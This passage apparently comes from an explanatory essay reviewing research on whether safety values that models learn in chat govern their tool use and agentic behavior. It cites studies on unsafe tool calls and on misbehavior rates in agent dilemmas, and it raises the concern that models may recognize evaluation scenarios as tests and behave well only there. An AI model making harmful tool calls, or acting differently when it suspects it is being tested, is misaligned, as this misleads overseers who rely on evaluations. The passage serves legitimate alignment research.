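However, models that learn to refuse harmful requests in text can also become less likely to act on them with tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained three models to refuse harmful requests, using only text without tool calls. The share of new harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points. Each result comes from a single training run, and other runs were inconclusive.

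### Why a new setting affects people and models differently

When people enter a new setting, as the transfer students in Wood and colleagues' study did, they lose cues for their habits but can keep their intentions. A model in a new setting may lose the cues for its good conduct if it learned that conduct as a response to a particular kind of conversation. Its professed values won't necessarily guide its behavior then, because they may be another response it learned in chat.

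A setting can also be new in one way and familiar in another. A request that comes with tools may be unlike a model's safety training but similar to its training in using tools. The unsafe calls could then be habit-like responses to a familiar cue, rather than what a model does when no cue is familiar. Current studies can't separate these explanations because they don't vary how much practice a model has had with each kind of task.

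The safety reminders suggest that models can often still refuse unsafe requests outside chat. Adding a few sentences to the prompt cut Llama's rate of unsafe calls from 37 to 11 percent, which would be hard to explain if the model had never learned to refuse such requests there. The reminder may work as it would for a person who forgets a resolution in a new place, or the model may simply be following an instruction.

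Kutasov and colleagues tested whether training on principles would carry over better than training on examples. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant behaved well in dilemmas similar to the test. This only lowered the average rate of misbehavior from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the training conversations also explained its conduct in terms of its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. If repeating the right action mattered most, the first set of conversations should have worked almost as well.

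They then used conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Misbehavior in the agent tests fell to about 1 percent, although the assistant in these conversations never faced a dilemma itself. The content of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19 percent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have.

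This is the closest result to an experiment that changes only what a model professes and then measures how it acts. It suggests that values a model learns to express in chat can govern its actions in an unfamiliar setting. It is weaker evidence about deliberation, because the assistant gave its reasons in its visible answers and the separate reasoning mode was off throughout this training.

The models may also have recognized the scenarios as tests. Anthropic published the scenarios after it had finished pretraining the models, so the pretraining data can't have included them, but a model can still notice that a story is contrived. Training might then teach it to spot ethics tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere. This is less likely because the model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment, though a model could recognize that as a test too.

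Other experiments suggest that principles affect what a model learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they should follow, then fine-tuned them on examples of behavior. In a simple case, two models learned the same preferences about cheese from the same conversations. One had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordable products, and the other on documents that explained them by a preference for American products. Each model then applied its own principle to other choices. The same fine-tuning therefore produced different dispositions, which a simple account of habit as repetition would not predict.

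OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar method. Training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI made little difference to its later behavior in realistic chat and agent tests. Effects on questions close to the documents tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. Anthropic found that the benefits of its documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but the two companies used different models, documents and tests. Neither company compared tasks a model had practiced a lot with tasks it had practiced little, so it is still unknown whether professed values have more influence in unfamiliar tasks.
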